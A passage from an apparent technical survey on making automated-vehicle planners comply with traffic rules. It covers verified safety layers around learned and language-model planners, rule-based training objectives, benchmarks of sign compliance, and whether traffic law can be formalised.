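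Existing law contains some rankings. The StVO allows hard braking for a compelling reason, which places avoiding a collision above braking smoothly. This helps with the conflict between keeping a safe distance and avoiding abrupt braking, which also arises in *SanDRA*, although somebody still has to define "compelling". The case for public regulation is strongest where a ranking shifts harm from one person to another, as in the choice between a more severe collision and one in which the vehicle is at fault. Manufacturers can reasonably decide how to rank passenger comfort.

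However, regulating only the order of the rules would not be enough. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could supply the rulebook and designers could add the risk measures and tolerances, but in the pedestrian example those additions determine which plan is chosen. The thresholds between Halder and colleagues' levels can have the same effect, and they are currently in the source code.

### What a guarantee means once violations are allowed

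Halder and colleagues prove that comparing scores gives the same result as comparing the rounded violations rule by rule. A plan that obeys every rule scores zero, so no plan that breaks one can beat it. Wongpiromsarn proves a similar result for uncertain futures. If any plan stays within the tolerance for every rule, the optimal plans are exactly those that do. An optimal plan therefore never includes a needless violation, but a sampling planner may miss the compliant plan. Halder and colleagues use their sampling planner only after an ordinary planner and a repair program have failed to find one.

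Ranking collision avoidance near the top does not prove that the car will avoid collisions, because the planner may overlook a safe plan or rely on a wrong forecast. In Halder and colleagues' design, a safety operator or an automated verifier should therefore check each rule-breaking plan, and the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre if the plan is rejected. *Lexicographic Mixed-Integer Motion Planning with STL Constraints*, an earlier paper by Halder, Christ and Althoff, used reachable sets to prevent collisions and ranked the other requirements. *Efficient Hybrid Hard–Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) also treats some requirements as strict, but includes speed limits among them as well as minimum distances.

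With such a check, the car can cross a solid line and still be proven not to collide as long as other road users obey the rules. But if a collision happens anyway, the operator can no longer argue that only others broke the rules.

Defenders of strict compliance can also reply that the broken-down car is a poor example of a forced violation. Waiting behind it is legal, even under R_I1, the motorway rule against stopping, so the set of rule-compliant trajectories contains at least the plan of standing still. The conflict arises only because the ranking treats progress as a rule and places it above a legal duty. On this view, legislators should write an exception for obstructed lanes into the rule itself, where lawyers can examine it and every manufacturer must apply it the same way.

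This reply is strong for common situations such as breakdowns and double-parked trucks, but weaker for emergencies, where no legal plan may exist and nobody has time to consult a lawyer or an operator. A ranking is hard to avoid there, since even a fail-safe stop in a motorway lane means ranking collision avoidance above R_I1. A remote operator could authorise passing the broken-down car, but the traffic behind would have to wait for an answer.

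## Putting a verified safety layer around a learned planner

Pek's safety layer kept the car safe even when the planner ignored all other traffic, because the layer's proof does not depend on where the plan comes from. This suggests that a learned planner does not itself need to be verified if it is used with such a layer.

Much of the research on adding verified safety layers to learned planners uses reinforcement learning, in which a planner tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to higher rewards. Developers usually encourage safe behavior by subtracting from the reward when a collision occurs. According to a dissertation by Krasowski (2024), this makes the planner safe only on average and guarantees nothing in situations unlike those in training.

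Suppose a planner gains 100 points for reaching its exit and loses 100 for a collision. Waiting for a large gap gets it there 90% of the time, for an average of 90 points. Forcing its way into a small gap succeeds 96% of the time and causes a collision the other 4%, for an average of 92. A planner that has learned perfectly will therefore force its way in. A larger penalty makes it more careful, but it will still accept some risk of collision under any finite penalty.

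*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "provably safe" for methods that rule out unsafe actions both during and after training. Such a method needs a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 only if the layer has proved action a safe in state s. For φ(s, a) to equal 1, every state that action a could lead to must be safe and offer at least one further action with φ = 1. By the same kind of induction that Pek uses for fail-safe trajectories, a car that starts with such an action always has another one. The function may reject safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

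### Three ways to intervene

Suppose a learned planner chooses among four accelerations, and the layer can prove only the two braking options safe. The table shows how often the car would take each action under different designs.

| Design | −4 m/s² | −2 m/s² | 0 m/s² | +2 m/s² | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | – |
| Masking | 33% | 67% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 45% | 55% | 0 | 0 | – |
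| Replacement with a fallback | 10% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Projection | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0 | – |

Masking removes the unsafe actions before the planner chooses. The planner is still twice as likely to choose gentle braking as firm braking, so masking does not distort how it explores the safe options. However, the layer has to check every action at every decision, which is manageable for a list of manoeuvres but difficult for a continuous range of steering and acceleration. Krasowski and colleagues handle a continuous range by shrinking it to a box with the same centre, which can exclude many safe actions.

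With replacement, the planner can choose any action, and the safety layer overrides unsafe choices. A prepared fallback is the substitute that takes the least computation, because the layer needs only one safe action. But in the example, 70% of decisions would trigger the fallback, and the planner would learn mostly about emergency braking.

Projection moves an unsafe choice to the nearest safe one, so it departs least from the planner's original choice. It needs a measure of distance, which exists for accelerations but not for a choice between stopping and changing lanes. It also keeps pushing the system to the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often leaves few safe actions for the next step, and that small rounding errors can make the optimisation problem unsolvable.

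With replacement and projection, the car may carry out a different action from the one the planner proposed. If the planner proposes to accelerate but the layer brakes instead, and the outcome is good, crediting the proposal teaches the planner to accelerate. Crediting the executed action avoids this, but some algorithms assume that their training data come from the planner's own choices. A third option is to credit the proposal and subtract a penalty for each intervention.

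Krasowski and colleagues compared the designs on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All the protected planners stayed safe, while unprotected ones still broke the limits after training had converged. On the drone task, replacement with random safe actions earned the highest average reward. Adding the penalty improved both replacement and projection, and raised them above the unprotected planners' average. Neither task involves other traffic, so the ranking may not hold for driving.

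### Lane changes on the motorway

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020), Krasowski, Wang and Althoff applied masking to motorway driving. They created each task by deleting one vehicle from a highD recording and giving the learned planner that vehicle's starting state and final position. The planner can change left, change right or continue in its lane. For each option, the safety layer generates trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds, adds full braking at the end and compares the result with a set-based prediction. It masks any option for which it finds no safe trajectory. If no options are left, a verified cruise controller takes over.

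They trained two kinds of network, one with a memory of earlier time steps and one without, and tested each with and without the safety layer. In each cell, the first result is for the network with memory.

| Training | Test | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without layer | Without layer | 1.3% / 0.8% | 95.0% / 97.1% |
| With layer | With layer | 0% / 0% | 87.5% / 75.4% |
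| Without layer | With layer | 0% / 0% | 87% / 87% |
| With layer | Without layer | 23% / 27% | 25% / 62% lower than without the layer in training |

The third row is good evidence that motion plans can still be verified when the planner is learned. Those planners were trained without a safety layer, and adding one afterwards still stopped them from causing collisions. It also lowered their goal-reaching rate by eight to ten percentage points. The zeros exclude collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause, such as being hit from behind by a recorded vehicle, which cannot react to it.

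The fourth row shows a danger of training with the layer. Planners trained with it crashed about twenty times as often as planners trained without it, because they had never experienced a dangerous situation and so had not learned to avoid one. If the layer failed on the road, they would be more likely to crash.

With the layer, training needed only one million steps instead of three million, but each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112 because the layer had to check every option. Overall, training took about 16 times as long. It therefore seems better to train a planner without the layer if it learns in simulation and add the layer before the car goes on the road, though a planner that learns in a real car needs the layer from the start.

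### Intersections

The safety layer reduced the planner's performance much more in towns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff used recordings from three intersections in Aachen and gave the planner 63 combinations of lane, direction and acceleration, plus a fallback. Their layer makes two checks. The lane check enforces safe distances, including those to vehicles in a lane the car would move into. The intersection check keeps the car out of the area where two paths cross if another vehicle could be there. The table shows how often the planner reached its goal in the tests, with the share of collisions it caused in brackets.

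| Checks | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Intersection only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

At two of the three sites, the lane check alone improved both safety and progress, probably because the planner learns more easily from a shorter list of sensible options. But only the two checks together prevented all collisions. At Heckstraße, there were more collisions with either check alone than with neither.

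With both checks, the planner failed to reach its goal in more than 70% of the tests. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this mainly to cautious parameters and expect that adding urban traffic rules to the layer would help. The layer ignores signs and traffic lights, so it cannot use the ego vehicle's right of way to rule out a conflict. The researchers left out a fourth junction because the protected planner mostly stopped there. They also removed all pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings, so the zeros in the last row cover only collisions with vehicles.

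Both studies use a fixed list of manoeuvres, which may not include the best one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff instead let the planner output continuous values that define a trajectory. The safety layer then moves this trajectory to the closest safe one, including during training. The layer uses invariably safe states, so its guarantee has no time limit, and they report that it does not impair the planner's performance. Of the 29 earlier methods in their overview of reinforcement learning for automated driving, only four guarantee safety for an unlimited time, all using masking, while methods that rely on rewards alone do not guarantee safety.

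### SanDRA: filtering the choices of a language model

A large language model can describe a traffic scene and give sensible-sounding reasons for a manoeuvre, but it has only a vague grasp of braking distances. *SanDRA*, which Lin, Illing and Althoff published in October 2025, lets such a model propose manoeuvres and uses reachable sets to filter them:

1. A program describes the scene in standard sentences, including the lanes, the ego vehicle's speed, and the distance and speed of each nearby vehicle. A passenger can add a wish such as "drive faster".
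2. The language model returns three pairs of actions, ranked from best to worst. Each pair combines a speed action (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right).
3. The program turns each pair into a temporal-logic formula. "Accelerate and stay in the lane" becomes G(a > 0.2) ∧ G(in_lane(current)), where a is the acceleration in m/s². "Move left" becomes F G(in_lane(left)), which means that from some moment on, the car is always in the left lane.
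4. The program can add the formulas for traffic rules. It then computes which states the car can reach while satisfying everything and avoiding the predicted areas.
5. It accepts the first pair whose reachable set never becomes empty during the period it checks. If all three fail, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

In one scenario, the ego vehicle approaches a traffic light at 7.7 m/s and the passenger wants to drive faster. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ranks three pairs of speed and lane actions. It puts accelerating into the right-hand lane first, moving there at constant speed second, and slowing down in the current lane third. The reachable set for the first pair is empty after 2.4 seconds because the vehicle ahead blocks all of it. The second pair fails for the same reason. The third passes, even against a set-based prediction.

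The third pair fails too once the program adds the rules on safe distance (R_G1), abrupt braking (R_G2) and speed (R_G3). The ego vehicle is going too fast to avoid a collision by braking smoothly if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. To satisfy R_G1 it would have to brake abruptly, which the paper's version of R_G2 allows only as part of a fail-safe manoeuvre. The program therefore rejects every proposal, and the ego vehicle makes a fail-safe stop.

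The rules have to be in the check because describing them in the prompt made the model's first proposal only slightly more likely to be safe across 800 recorded urban scenarios. With three proposals, at least one was safe in 99.8% of cases on average. These tests used the recorded motion of the other vehicles and left out the traffic rules, which many of the recorded drivers had broken.

The check took 0.033 seconds on average, compared with 5.56 seconds for GPT-4o and 0.67 for a much smaller model on a local computer. Checking all twelve possible pairs without a language model was also faster than querying one. A car at 20 m/s covers 111 metres in 5.56 seconds, so GPT-4o with that response time would have been too slow to make these decisions on a road.

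### The closed-loop test

Lin, Illing and Althoff also ran the program in a motorway simulator, in which the ego vehicle's decisions affect what happens next. They compared it with DiLu, a language-model driver with a memory of past situations but no formal check. They tested both on four lanes with moderate traffic, four lanes with dense traffic and five lanes with dense traffic. For each setting, they used ten random seeds and ran every seed three times. Each run lasted 30 steps of 0.2 seconds.

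They tried two predictions of other vehicles' motion, a most-likely path at constant velocity and a set-based prediction, each with and without the traffic rules. The cells list the three settings in order. The distances include only completed runs.

| Method | Runs without collision | Steps with fallback braking | Steps obeying all rules, out of 30 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3 / 53.3 / 76.7% | – | 12.3 / 8.0 / 9.6 | 116.5 / 94.8 / 102.4 m |
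| Most likely path, no rules | 83.3 / 73.3 / 83.3% | 6.5 / 6.8 / 7.3% | 15.3 / 10.9 / 11.1 | 114.4 / 93.7 / 98.7 m |
| Most likely path, with rules | 100 / 96.7 / 100% | 25.2 / 25.0 / 26.1% | 20.0 / 19.9 / 20.3 | 84.4 / 68.4 / 72.5 m |
| Set-based, no rules | 100 / 100 / 100% | 3.8 / 7.4 / 7.9% | 16.5 / 14.1 / 13.1 | 113.6 / 88.6 / 86.4 m |
| Set-based, with rules | 100 / 100 / 100% | 25.9 / 26.9 / 25.8% | 20.8 / 20.9 / 20.2 | 85.6 / 70.1 / 72.2 m |

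The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows. The filter that relied on the most likely path still let the car collide in about a fifth of the runs, and in moderate traffic it did slightly worse than DiLu. With set-based prediction, the car never collided and used the fallback about as rarely. The two filters also checked different lengths of time ahead, 3 seconds for the most likely path and 1.6 seconds for the sets, so the type of prediction may not account for the whole difference.

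The perfect score is a test result that the proof alone does not guarantee, because a non-empty reachable set may contain no drivable trajectory. The simulated car also received one of five standard commands, such as "lane left" or "faster", instead of following a trajectory from the set. The fallback was a "slower" command with stronger braking. Even if the true failure rate were 3% per run, 90 runs of six seconds each without a collision would not be surprising.

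Adding the rules to the set-based check raised fallback braking to about 26% of steps and cut the distance in moderate traffic by a quarter, mostly because the simulator started most runs with the ego vehicle too close to the vehicle ahead. No ordinary action could then satisfy "always keep a safe distance", so the car had to brake until the gap was large enough. The 26% share is about eight steps, or 1.6 seconds, and would probably be lower in longer runs.

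Even when the check included the rules, the car obeyed all three in only 20 to 21 of the 30 steps. One reason is that the fallback does not have to obey the rules, so the car can break R_G1 until it has restored its distance. Another is that the program checks the rules only against the most likely path of other vehicles, even when it uses sets to exclude collisions. If the vehicle ahead brakes unexpectedly, the car stays safe but may end up too close. The set-based check also requires larger gaps, which led to more braking, often without a valid reason under R_G2.

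The paper's figures for rule compliance are slightly inconsistent. In the first setting, the car obeyed R_G1 in 28.4 of 30 steps, R_G2 in 25.3 and R_G3 in all 30. Even if it never broke two rules in the same step, it must have obeyed all three in at least 23.7 steps, but the table gives 20.8 and the paper does not explain the difference. By either figure, the check improved compliance considerably, but the car still broke rules in some steps.

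### A filter without a proof

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, use a similar layer but do not try to prove anything. FlowDrive, a learned planner with some added rules, and PDM-Closed, an entirely rule-based planner, each propose a trajectory. A shared check rejects a trajectory if it leads to an at-fault collision within two seconds, assuming that everyone else continues at constant velocity. If both trajectories pass, a scoring function chooses between them. If neither passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², and nothing checks that manoeuvre.

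On 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded driving, the two original planners caused 25 collisions each. Each had its own check, but it worked only below 5 m/s and braked about half as hard as the shared check. The combined system caused 16 collisions with the shared check and 40 without any check. With the shared check, the planners caused 15 and 17 collisions when used alone. The safety gain therefore came from the stricter check and harder braking, while having two planners improved the driving. When one planner's proposal failed the check, the other's usually passed, so the car needed its emergency brake in only 0.12% of steps.

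Le Large and colleagues classify ten of the 16 remaining collisions as faults in the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin with a collision already under way, and two as the other vehicle's fault. The last four come from the constant-velocity forecast and noisy perception data. Four failures in 1,118 scenarios is few for such a simple check, which suggests that a forecast is good enough for most ordinary traffic.

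The forecast fails when a road user does something unexpected, such as braking hard, which a set-based prediction would include. Such events are rare in recorded traffic, so a benchmark of ordinary driving probably underestimates the benefit of a proof.

### What the layer does not check

The safety layer limits what the planner may do, but how well the car drives within those limits still depends on the planner. A car that stays parked at the roadside forever satisfies the collision proof, and the urban tests show how poor the driving can be. Most such layers also leave out the traffic rules. Krasowski and colleagues note that research on provably safe reinforcement learning has mostly dealt with simpler requirements, such as keeping a system stable or away from forbidden areas.

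The learned planner remains unverified. Nobody can tell from a year of safe driving with the safety layer whether the planner has learned to drive well or has come to depend on the layer's corrections. Developers can get some idea by recording how often the layer intervenes, and by testing the planner without it in simulation, as in the motorway study.

Like Pek's proof, these guarantees depend on correct perception, which Krasowski and colleagues say has to be verified as well. The lane-change and intersection tests did not cover perception errors, because they took positions from recordings rather than the car's own sensors.

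## Teaching the rules to the planner during training

A safety layer can reject illegal plans, but the planner may keep proposing them. The car then often has to fall back on braking, as it did in the *SanDRA* tests with traffic rules. Some researchers therefore want the planner to learn the rules during training, so that a checker rarely has to intervene. Many human drivers break the rules, so imitating them is not enough, and developers have to add the rules to the training objective or to the situations the planner trains on.

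### Robustness as a training signal

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps that improve a numerical objective. The training program finds the direction of each step by computing a gradient, which measures how sensitive the objective is to each part of the planned trajectory and, through the trajectory, to each parameter. Robustness seems suitable as an objective, but the minimum and maximum operations used to compute it cause difficulties.

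Suppose a plan has to keep a margin above zero at four moments, and the margins are 0.5, 0.6, 2 and 3 metres. The robustness of the "always" requirement is the smallest margin, 0.5 metres. Slightly changing any other margin would not affect it, so the entire gradient goes to the first moment. Training then improves only that moment until the second margin becomes the smallest, when the gradient moves to the second moment.

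A common remedy is the soft minimum, −(1/β) · ln Σ exp(−β·x), which depends on all the margins. At β = 1 it gives −ln(0.607 + 0.549 + 0.135 + 0.050) = −0.29, so a plan that obeys the rule counts as breaking it. At β = 10 it gives 0.47, close to the true minimum, but the gradient is again almost zero for the two larger margins.

Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) propose a different approximation in *SparseMax-∂STL*. It sets a threshold so that the margins below it fall short by a chosen total, γ. With γ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.65, and the first two margins fall short by 0.15 and 0.05. These two share the gradient in a 3:1 ratio, and the others get exactly zero.

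| Method | Value | Gradient at 0.5 m | at 0.6 m | at 2 m | at 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 0.50 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | −0.29 | 45% | 41% | 10% | 4% |
| Soft minimum, β = 10 | 0.47 | 73% | 27% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Sparsemax, γ = 0.2 | 0.49 | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0 |

The soft minimum is cautious because it underestimates robustness, but the soft maximum, which replaces the maximum in "eventually" and "or", overestimates it. Suppose a gap must become safe at one of four moments but is 0.1 metres short at all of them. The true robustness is −0.1, but at β = 10 the soft maximum is −0.1 + ln(4)/10 = +0.04, so the violation counts as compliance. In simulations by Damera and colleagues, an optimiser using this kind of score returned a trajectory that violated its specification.

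Subtracting the largest possible error from the soft maximum prevents such false passes, but over a long plan the gradient spreads across many harmless moments. In a simulated task for a robot arm working next to a person, the share of the gradient that reached the violating moments fell from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds. With sparsemax, which provably never overestimates robustness, the share stayed at 1. These tests optimised single robot trajectories, so they don't show how much sparsemax would help a driving planner learn.

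### Adding rules to the imitation loss

A planner that learns by imitation minimises a loss, which measures how far its trajectories are from those of an expert. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, add penalties for breaking rules. They use a diffusion planner, a network that starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a plausible trajectory remains. Starting from the trained planner of *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), they train a small set of extra parameters to minimise

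imitation loss + 0.004 · Σ w_i · J_i.

The six costs J_i cover collisions, lane boundaries, speed limits, physical feasibility, comfort and progress. Collisions have the largest weight, 2.5, and speed limits have 0.8. Each cost is close to zero for a compliant plan and grows roughly with the square of the violation, so the speed-limit cost is about four times as high at 20 km/h over the limit as at 10 km/h over.

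The alternative is guidance, which leaves the trained network unchanged. As the network removes noise, a program repeatedly nudges the trajectory to lower a penalty for breaking rules. This makes it easy to switch to another country's rules, but Ye and colleagues object that the planner learns nothing from it. *DriveSafer* (2026) uses both training and correction. Its planner is trained with safety losses, but a program still varies the planner's preferred trajectory by 5% in heading and speed, shifts it sideways by less than a metre, and outputs the safest version. According to the paper, this step is necessary partly because diffusion planners are random.

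Ye and colleagues tested their planner on three sets of simulated nuPlan scenarios with reactive traffic. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after the rule training.

| Test set | Overall | Avoiding collisions | Speed limit | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 82.7 → 81.4 | 93.0 → 94.0 | 98.3 → 98.9 | 96.6 → 94.9 |
| Random | 82.8 → 84.5 | 94.1 → 96.4 | 97.1 → 98.0 | 97.7 → 96.9 |
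| Hard | 68.9 → 70.6 | 87.0 → 92.1 | 97.4 → 98.3 | 92.7 → 90.1 |

In the hard scenarios, the planner lost about 40% fewer points for collisions. It also made less progress in all three sets, and this outweighed the gain in safety on the validation set.

The collision cost requires a gap of half a metre plus a distance that depends on how fast the ego vehicle is closing in, so it is not a version of the safe-distance law. A car driving at 130 km/h one metre behind another at the same speed receives practically no penalty, whereas R_G1 requires about 14 metres.

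### Rewarding compliance

In reinforcement learning, the rule check doesn't need a gradient, because the planner only has to receive a score for what it tries. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, used this method in November 2026 to teach parts of the UK Highway Code to an end-to-end network. The network receives a camera image and a text description of the car's state, and outputs throttle and steering. It first learned to imitate an automated driver in the CARLA simulator. The rule training then worked as follows:

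1. The network proposes four actions for the same image.
2. A simple vehicle model predicts the car's state a moment later for each action.
3. A second network, which stays fixed, lists facts about the scene, such as a wet road or a pedestrian waiting to cross. A logic program uses them to determine which rules apply.
4. Each applicable rule scores +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if not. The reward is the average score plus a small bonus for satisfied rules, minus the squared difference from the expert's action.
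5. The training program makes the actions with above-average rewards more likely.

With the best of three training algorithms, the overall violation rate fell from 7.07% to 2.41%. The average scores for each rule imply the following rates for the cases where it applied:

| Rule | Violations after imitation | Violations after rule training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed suited to the conditions | 4% | 0 |
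| Safe following distance | 12.5% | about 10% |
| Giving way to pedestrians and cyclists | 100% | 0 |

After imitation training, the network kept to a suitable speed on icy roads in only 43.6% of cases, because the expert it imitated did not always do so either. Rule training raised this to 100%. When Dagda and colleagues left one rule out of the reward and trained again, the behaviour that rule describes changed most, which suggests that the rewards, and not just the extra training, caused the improvement.

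The perfect result for giving way does not show that the network yields safely, because the check tests only whether the car begins to slow down. A car that slows slightly and then drives in front of the pedestrian could pass. The network also predicted actions for about 3,600 stored images rather than driving, and the same program that had supplied the rewards evaluated those predictions. If that program failed to detect a pedestrian, the error would affect both the training and the test.

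Following distance barely improved, which Dagda and colleagues attribute to its dependence on what other vehicles do over a longer period. A reward that covers only the next moment does little to improve it. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a network to estimate how well the car will obey the rules from the present scene onwards. Their reward is the robustness of R_G1, a simplified R_I2 and a new rule, R_I6, which requires the car to be in the rightmost lane when it passes a no-overtaking sign.

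If the ego vehicle is overtaking a long lorry and such a sign stands ahead, a planner with a two-second horizon detects no violation until it is too late to finish overtaking or drop back. The network can learn that scenes like this end in a violation. A conventional CommonRoad planner generates the candidate trajectories and uses the network's estimate as a cost, so it can avoid or abandon the manoeuvre earlier. Huang and colleagues report that this method predicted and prevented violations beyond the planning horizon on recorded German motorway traffic.

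### Rewards that need a memory

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the reward depends only on the current state. R_G1 breaks this assumption because it permits a short gap two seconds after a cut-in but not four seconds after, even if the two scenes look identical. A planner that receives only the current scene would get different rewards for the same behaviour, with no way to learn why. Giving it the whole history would help, but the input would become very large when rules cover long periods.

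A reward machine stores only what the rule needs. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, published in August, build one from a formula by turning it into an automaton with clocks. Applied to "after a cut-in, the car restores its gap within 3 seconds", their method would work roughly like this:

- Before any cut-in, the automaton is in an accepting state, and the planner earns a reward of, say, 0.1 per step.
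- A cut-in starts a clock. Half of the automaton's weight moves to a waiting state that earns nothing, so the reward drops to 0.05.
- If the gap becomes safe within three seconds, the reward returns to 0.1. If not, that half of the reward is lost for good.

The planner receives the automaton's state and the clock as extra inputs, so it can distinguish a short gap two seconds after a cut-in from one four seconds after. If a second cut-in happens before the first is resolved, the planner needs another clock. Bozkurt and colleagues limit the memory to a fixed number of entries, 50 in their experiments, and count exceeding that limit as a failure.

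They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand. When the task included a deadline, planners with reward machines still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs, but planners trained on robustness with access to past observations did much worse. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) applies a related design to a simple motorway simulator, with formulas such as "a car is in front and too close".

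*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) addresses another weakness of robustness rewards. A score given only at the end of a run does little to show which actions helped. The method splits the formula into subgoals, assigns a time to each, and rewards the planner for getting closer to the current subgoal. For example, "reach A and B within 160 steps" might become "reach A at step 35 and B at step 120". In a simple navigation task, the planner succeeded in 11.7% of tests with robustness alone and 89.0% with the full method.

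However, TGPO does not handle formulas that contain "or" or that place an "eventually" inside an "always". The cut-in rule does both (its "if … then" counts as an "or"), so TGPO would have to be extended before it could be used to teach a planner even this simple rule.

### How well do planners obey traffic signs?

In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 5,800 simulated scenes on road layouts from Moscow. The scenes cover 34 signs from the Russian traffic code, 91% of which have a German equivalent. In many scenes, breaking the rule would give the planner an advantage, for example because the prohibited route is the shortest. A run succeeds only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

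The standard planners' success rates, averaged over scenario types, ranged from 2.9% to 9.0%. The table shows two of these planners, a retrained version of one, and the best planner with hand-written sign rules.

| Planner | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | Overall success | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 2.0% | 10.2% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 73.7% |
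| PlanT-2 (imitation) | 5.8% | 29.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 5.9% | 56.1% |
| PlanT-2, retrained | 57.2% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 58.4% | 72.3% | 74.8% |
| CaRL with hand-written rules | 80.6% | 95.2% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 80.0% | 81.3% |

CaRL reached its destination in nearly three-quarters of the runs but almost never satisfied both conditions, so a planner can get a good ordinary driving score while almost completely failing to obey signs. These planners had no explicit access to the rules, so their low scores do not show that they are unable to learn them.

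Smirnova and colleagues retrained PlanT-2 by giving it inputs for the signs and changing the examples it imitated. Eight planners with hand-written constraints, such as braking before a stop line, drove through 23,200 separate training scenes, and PlanT-2 learned from the best successful runs. *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) also uses rules to create training data.

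The retrained planner responds to the signs. When the researchers removed the signs' identity from its input in 580 scenes, its success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. In the full test, it broke the rule in 3.4% of runs, and in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign but failed to arrive. It also collided in 12.0% of runs, so a planner that learned to obey signs would still need a collision check. Real cars must also recognise the signs, which the benchmark supplies as data.

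### Training on provoked violations

Ordinary traffic seldom puts a planner in situations where a rule is hard to obey. *TrafficSignBench* uses scenes designed to do so, while *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, by Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues including Althoff (2025), searches automatically for the planner's current weaknesses. Its example is two ships on the open sea, and the rules resemble a traffic rule with a deadline. If an encounter with a risk of collision lasts 60 seconds, the ship that has to give way must turn by at least 20° within the next 75 seconds and resolve the risk within 150.

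In each round of training, a search program varies the other ship's course to find one that makes the planner break the rule. The other ship must obey the rules that apply to it, so the violation is the planner's fault. The planner then trains on these scenarios. The ranges in the table cover three search methods.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training on provoked violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios: satisfied the formula | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
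| Random scenarios: rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Random scenarios: complied when it applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Random scenarios: reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Provoked scenarios: complied when the rule applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

The two kinds of training look equally good in the first row because it includes scenarios in which the rule did not apply, which made up 79% of the total with ordinary training. Where the rule applied, the planner with ordinary training broke it more than a fifth of the time. Training on provoked violations halved that rate, but the ship then reached its goal in fewer than half of the runs. The last row probably exaggerates the benefit, because its scenarios come from the pools used to train the improved planners.

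### Satisfying the formula and missing its purpose

Müller and colleagues distinguish between the two ways of satisfying a formula because a planner can raise its compliance rate by avoiding situations in which the rule applies. Sometimes that is sensible, as when a ship changes course early. But a flawed formula is more harmful in training than in monitoring. A monitor that uses the flawed yellow-light formula of 2022 misses some violations, but a planner trained on it could learn to ignore yellow lights, because driving on until the rule no longer applies is not penalised. Developers can check for this by counting how often a rule applied as well as how often the planner broke it, and by testing the planner with a separate, more detailed check.

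Even with a perfect formula, a lower violation rate does not prove that a planner will always obey the rule. If a planner passed 3,600 independent tests without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,200, at 95% confidence. At two decisions per second, that would be one violation every ten minutes that the rule applied. A test like that of Dagda and colleagues gives weaker evidence, because images from the same drive are not independent. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a planner with the highest possible expected reward satisfies its formula with probability 1, but no finite number of test runs can confirm that a trained planner has reached that maximum.

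*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) directly compares teaching planners the rules with enforcing them. In its tests, planners given rule information during training still frequently broke the rules and collided, while a planner restricted to verified actions always complied and never collided. Müller and colleagues also recommend a safeguard around their trained planner if it must always comply. Training on the rules could reduce how often such a safeguard intervenes, but these studies mostly report compliance rates and driving scores, which do not measure that reduction.

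## Can traffic law be made precise enough to check?

Monitors, safety layers and planners trained on rules all use their formulas without checking them against the law. If a formula does not match the law, a car can satisfy it and still drive illegally, and no proof based on that formula will reveal the problem. Researchers disagree about how much of traffic law can be expressed as formulas and who should decide what the formulas contain.

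### The sceptical case

Many legal duties are not defined in measurable terms. Section 3(2) of the StVO forbids impeding traffic by driving too slowly "without good reason", and section 1 requires constant caution and mutual consideration. A human driver can judge what is considerate towards a hesitant cyclist, but no fixed speed or distance defines it.

Prakken (2017) examined such problems in Dutch law in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, or might do so. It covers dangerous driving that no specific rule forbids. It also overrides any specific rule when following that rule would be dangerous, so every specific rule has an unwritten exception whose cases nobody can list in advance.

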